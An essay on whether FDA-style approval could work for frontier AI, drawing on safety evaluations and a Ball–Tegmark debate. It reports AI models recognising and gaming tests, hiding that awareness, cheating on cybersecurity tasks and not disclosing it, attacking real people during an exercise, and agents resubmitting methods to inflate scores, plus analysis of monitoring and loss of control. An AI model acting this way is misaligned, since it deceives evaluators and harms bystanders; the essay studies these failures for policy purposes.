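A drug company that tests for heart-rhythm problems knows it has to show that the average QT interval rises by less than 10 milliseconds. AI developers have no comparable figure for most of the dangers that worry regulators. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in 2026, expert teams used the model on difficult biology tasks. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the new model had not crossed its higher threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with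 the decision but complained that nobody outside the company knew what number would have changed it.

If a developer doesn't know the number, it can't tell whether a new safety method would help it win approval. The 15 days also measure how much the model speeds up research, which is only loosely related to how many people it might kill. Researchers can't measure that risk directly, the way they can count ulcers among 8,000 patients, because they can't run a trial in which some volunteers try to start a pandemic.

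Everyday failures are easier to measure, because researchers can count how often a model flatters a user, invents a fact or reveals private information. Requiring approval might therefore lead AI developers to reduce the failures they measure but overlook others, much as painkiller companies reduced stomach bleeding, which they measured, while Merck's trial plan overlooked heart attacks.

The FDA also approves a drug for a particular disease. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, points out that regulators can then ask the fairly simple question of whether the drug works against an agreed end point (the outcome a trial is designed to measure). Makers of general-purpose AI rarely make claims specific enough to test in this way. A system that works under controlled conditions may still fail in real use, and judging its performance there takes people who know the field it is used in.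 AI Now adds that regulators have focused on AI's risks and neglected its benefits, so they lack the evidence to decide whether a risk is worth taking.

One of Dean Ball's main objections in his debate with Tegmark was that AI is a general technology. He said a regulator for such a technology would have to be either very broad or very narrow, and he doubted that politicians would keep it narrow, according to The Cognitive Revolution's transcript. Tegmark replied that he would be happy to start with one light requirement, that a company make a good quantitative case that its model won't overthrow the US government.

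Tegmark's answer avoids listing every use, but the company would still have to estimate a probability. Tegmark and three students made a similar estimate for a popular proposal for controlling superintelligence, and found that control failed 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. A developer could choose different assumptions and report a much lower number, and the regulator would have no record of past disasters to check it against.

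### Models that recognise the test

Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests because engineers had programmed them to detect the tests. AI models can learn to detect tests without anybody programming them to. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that search for the file containing the scoring code and reason about what the grader will reward.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release and published some of its results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

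A model that considers this possibility doesn't necessarily conclude that it is in a test, or change what it does. But a pass mark is useful only if the model behaves about as well in real use as in the test. Suppose a regulator approves any model that misbehaves in at most 1% of test runs. One model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and in 0.5% when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of the regulator's runs, its measured rate is

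0.96 × 0.5% + 0.04 × 10% = 0.88%,

so it passes. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real uses, its rate there is

0.05 × 0.5% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.5%,

which is almost eleven times as high.

The regulator could count only the runs in which the model showed no suspicion, about 40 out of 1,000. Even if the model behaved perfectly in all 40, the regulator could be 95% confident only that the true rate of bad behavior was below about 7%. Automated tests are cheap, so the regulator could do 7,500 runs and get about 300 without suspicion. Perfect behavior in all 300 would rule out a rate above about 1% with the same confidence. But this works only if a model's suspicion shows in its output. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, reports that in AISI's tests an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

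A regulator would most need to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Anthropic reported that awareness of the test seemed to affect a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was or whether it made behaviour better or worse. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour rose when a model's awareness of being tested was removed and fell when it was added. If that holds for newer models, their test results make them look safer than they are.

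Improvement is also hard to interpret when a model can recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. They disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Drug trials have a related problem, since patients who know they are getting a new drug may report feeling better. Researchers address this by not telling patients whether they have the drug or a placebo, but in an AI trial they would have to keep the product itself from recognising the test.

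A failed test is still informative. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence even if a model seems to think it is in a simulation. A regulator can therefore trust a failed test more than a passed one, but approval depends on passing tests.

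Cheating also affects tests of ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI gave five frontier models cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most did not disclose it when asked.

Better tests could solve part of the problem. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, showed that simple classifiers applied to the internal activity of an older model, Llama 3.3, could separate test prompts from real ones. An evaluator could use such a classifier to check whether a new test resembles real use before relying on it. If regulators gave no credit for tests that models can distinguish from real use, realistic tests would become valuable to developers, much as cheaper heart tests did to drug companies.

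### Capability that looks like safety

A developer may also be able to pass a safety test just by building a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting general gains in ability as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues combined chat models' results on a dozen ordinary tests, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, into one capability score. They then ranked the models by that score and by each safety test, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. A figure of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative figure means that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety test.

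| Safety test | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model knows everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −46% to −53% |
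| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |

Even two measures of the same property can capture different things. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Across language models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 96% correlation with accuracy, while another measure had a 20% correlation. A regulator that chose the Brier score would mostly reward accuracy.

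A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, users benefit whatever the developer calls the work. But Ren and colleagues note that more capable models, while less prone to accidents, could be used to do more harm, so a rising score on TruthfulQA is no reason to worry less about misuse. A low correlation also doesn't prove that a test is good. The study only covers models from 2024 or earlier, and developers may since have trained newer ones to be less sycophantic.

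### Does more money buy more safety?

More spending probably does reduce harms that researchers can already measure, and surprisingly little may be enough. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents as safety researchers. They chose ten failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, and a small open model for each. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying each for about half an hour on one chip, and reading one another's results. The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests that the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

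For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, plus the price of the chips.

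In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The improved model scored 65% on a behavioural audit of the same ten failures, close to the 72% Anthropic reached with its full process. At these prices, developers could make models much safer without spending a noticeably larger share of their budgets on safety.

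The agents cheated in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. A developer that had to reach a pass mark could do the same unless the regulator counted every attempt.

This approach needs a test to improve against, and Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare failures may not have one. Money to prevent those failures would have to go to open-ended research, which is much harder to judge. Chen and colleagues say their results may not apply to such research, and cite Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on work that is hard to supervise, because people's flawed judgment lets errors pass unnoticed. A regulator would have the same difficulty judging whether a developer had spent an extra billion dollars well.

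### A lead of a few months

AI developers have no protection from rival models comparable to a drug's market exclusivity. AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, perform about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

Delay would cost an AI developer more than a drug company. A six-month review would take up 5% of the sales period of a drug with ten years of protection, but it could erase an AI developer's whole lead if open models didn't have to wait too. Regulators would have trouble keeping those models out, because people can download them from abroad.

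A model that earns $10 billion a year would still bring in $3 billion to $6 billion before open models caught up, roughly 10 to 20 times the $310 million estimated earlier for a year of testing. The lack of exclusivity therefore weakens the incentive to pass the tests but doesn't remove it. It is a bigger problem for new safety methods, which rivals can use for free once a developer publishes them. AI companies may have to develop these methods jointly, as drug companies did with the newer heart and kidney tests.

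### Harm before the sale

An experimental drug rarely hurts anyone except the volunteers in the trial, but an AI model with internet access can affect people outside the test. In the July exercise, agents attempted the same cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 of them an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the rate in ordinary use would presumably be much lower.

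Developers also use models themselves before selling them. Mowshowitz cites an estimate that AI has made Anthropic's AI research about 1.9 times as fast. An unapproved drug earns its maker nothing, but an unapproved model could still write code and run experiments for its developer. Refusing approval would therefore take away only part of the developer's reward for building the model, and would leave some of the danger from its use.

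AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development itself. Drug law has a partial answer, since a company must show the FDA its plans before the first human trial as well as seek approval before sale. *Certified Safe* proposes a similar rule for AI, requiring permission before a large training run. But a drug company has results from cells and animals before its first human trial, while an AI developer about to start a large training run has only smaller models to test, which may lack the abilities that make the larger one dangerous.

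### Who can judge the evidence?

FDA reviewers can analyse a company's data for themselves, but outside evaluators of AI often depend on what the developer chooses to share. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, assessed how well Mythos 5.2 could do AI research. It worked without pay, with access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. A drug company doesn't get to edit the FDA's review. METR disclosed its arrangement with Anthropic, and there is no sign that Anthropic changed the conclusions.

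AI Now argues that producing information is central to the FDA's work. Before the agency existed, much of the drug industry was opaque. By making companies do research and document it, the FDA helped create a field of expertise. It publishes material from companies' files and writes its own analyses, which sometimes contradict the companies' analyses. On this view, the shortage of qualified AI evaluators is a reason to start requiring evidence, because the requirement would help train them.

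Better information would help buyers, courts and researchers even if every developer did only the minimum, but somebody has to act on it. AI Now notes that doctors, who must work in their patients' interest, provide a second line of defence against bad drugs. Few people play that role for AI. Employers, banks and police forces often use AI systems on other people, who may not know and may be unable to object.

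### Capture, old assumptions and rivals abroad

Ball's other objections are mostly about how a regulator would change over time. One is that threatened industries would capture it. Tegmark accepted that such rules could get very political, and his own campaign shows why. By his account, people signed his institute's call to prohibit superintelligence for different reasons. Mike Mullen, a former head of the US military, worried about losing control. Senator Bernie Sanders worried about the power of a few companies, and religious leaders worried about human dignity. A regulator that answered to all of them would struggle to stick to a short list of catastrophes.

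Ball also argues that this kind of regulation locks in the assumptions of its time. The FDA judges drugs by average results in large groups, he says, because people once thought a disease was much the same in everybody. Scientists now know that one patient's cancer differs from another's, but the people who run today's trials have an interest in keeping that kind of trial. The slow move away from animal tests supports his point.

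Assumptions about AI go out of date even faster. In early 2024 Ball opposed SB 1047, a Californian safety bill, because he wasn't convinced that larger models would bring serious biological or cyber risks. He changed his mind later that year because of OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before it answers, and went on to support SB 53, a narrower law. His experience supports flexible rules, but it also shows how quickly a well-informed sceptic can come to find a danger plausible.

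Ball thinks the United States would lose a lot by slowing down while other countries don't. In reply, Tegmark distinguished a race for economic and military power, using AI tools that countries can control, from a race to build uncontrollable superintelligence, which he said would be suicidal. He expects China's leaders to forbid the second race because they wouldn't tolerate a threat to their own power. He has little direct evidence for this beyond Elon Musk's story of a meeting with Chinese officials. His reply also doesn't address the possibility that a long review of useful American models would let Chinese ones catch up, even if neither country ever built superintelligence.

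### Harms too large for lawsuits

Ball generally prefers to let people sue over harm and to write standards once companies and courts have more experience. But he conceded that this approach fails for the largest harms. If somebody used a model to cause a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, he said, the victims could bankrupt OpenAI and still not recover their losses. Even a company worth $1 trillion could pay only 1% of that, and a disaster that killed everybody would leave nobody alive to bring a lawsuit.

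Tegmark argued that learning from mistakes worked for fire and cars, but that even one mistake with a hydrogen bomb or a superintelligence would be too many. Ball agreed that such extreme risks can justify government action in advance, but he would rather put the controls elsewhere, for example by requiring companies that synthesise DNA to screen their orders for dangerous sequences. Screening could stop some biological attacks whichever model the attacker used, but it would do much less about a model that escaped human control.

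He also expected leading developers to run a credible safety test even if no law required it, and not to release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide wouldn't have sold it either if they had known what it did. Four developers have since weakened or dropped their promises to pause, which is further evidence against relying on goodwill.

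Much of the remaining disagreement is about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%, though he later wrote that he had made up the figure on the spot. Tegmark put the chance of losing control of superintelligence at over 90% without something like an FDA for AI. Evidence about drug companies can't settle a difference that large.

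### Where AI has the advantage

Human drug trials typically take about seven years, so a company can wait that long to learn whether a safer design worked, while AI developers can often find out within a day. In the trial on Opus 4.8, the agent tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. Researchers can also rerun the same model under slightly different conditions, which is impossible with a patient. AI developers have less of an advantage with failures that appear only after a model has worked on its own for days.

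Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models. Drug regulation hit small companies hardest, but an AI rule limited to developers that spend billions on research would spare most start-ups. With so few companies to oversee, an agency could get to know each one well, but it would have few cases to learn from and might come to depend on those companies for expertise.

AI developers can also fix problems faster. A company that runs a model on its own computers can correct it for every customer at once or switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, while a drug company has to get its pills back from pharmacies and patients. This makes it less dangerous to approve a model on limited evidence, if somebody notices the problem in time. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor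 AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A developer also can't recall an open-weight model, because downloaded copies will keep working.
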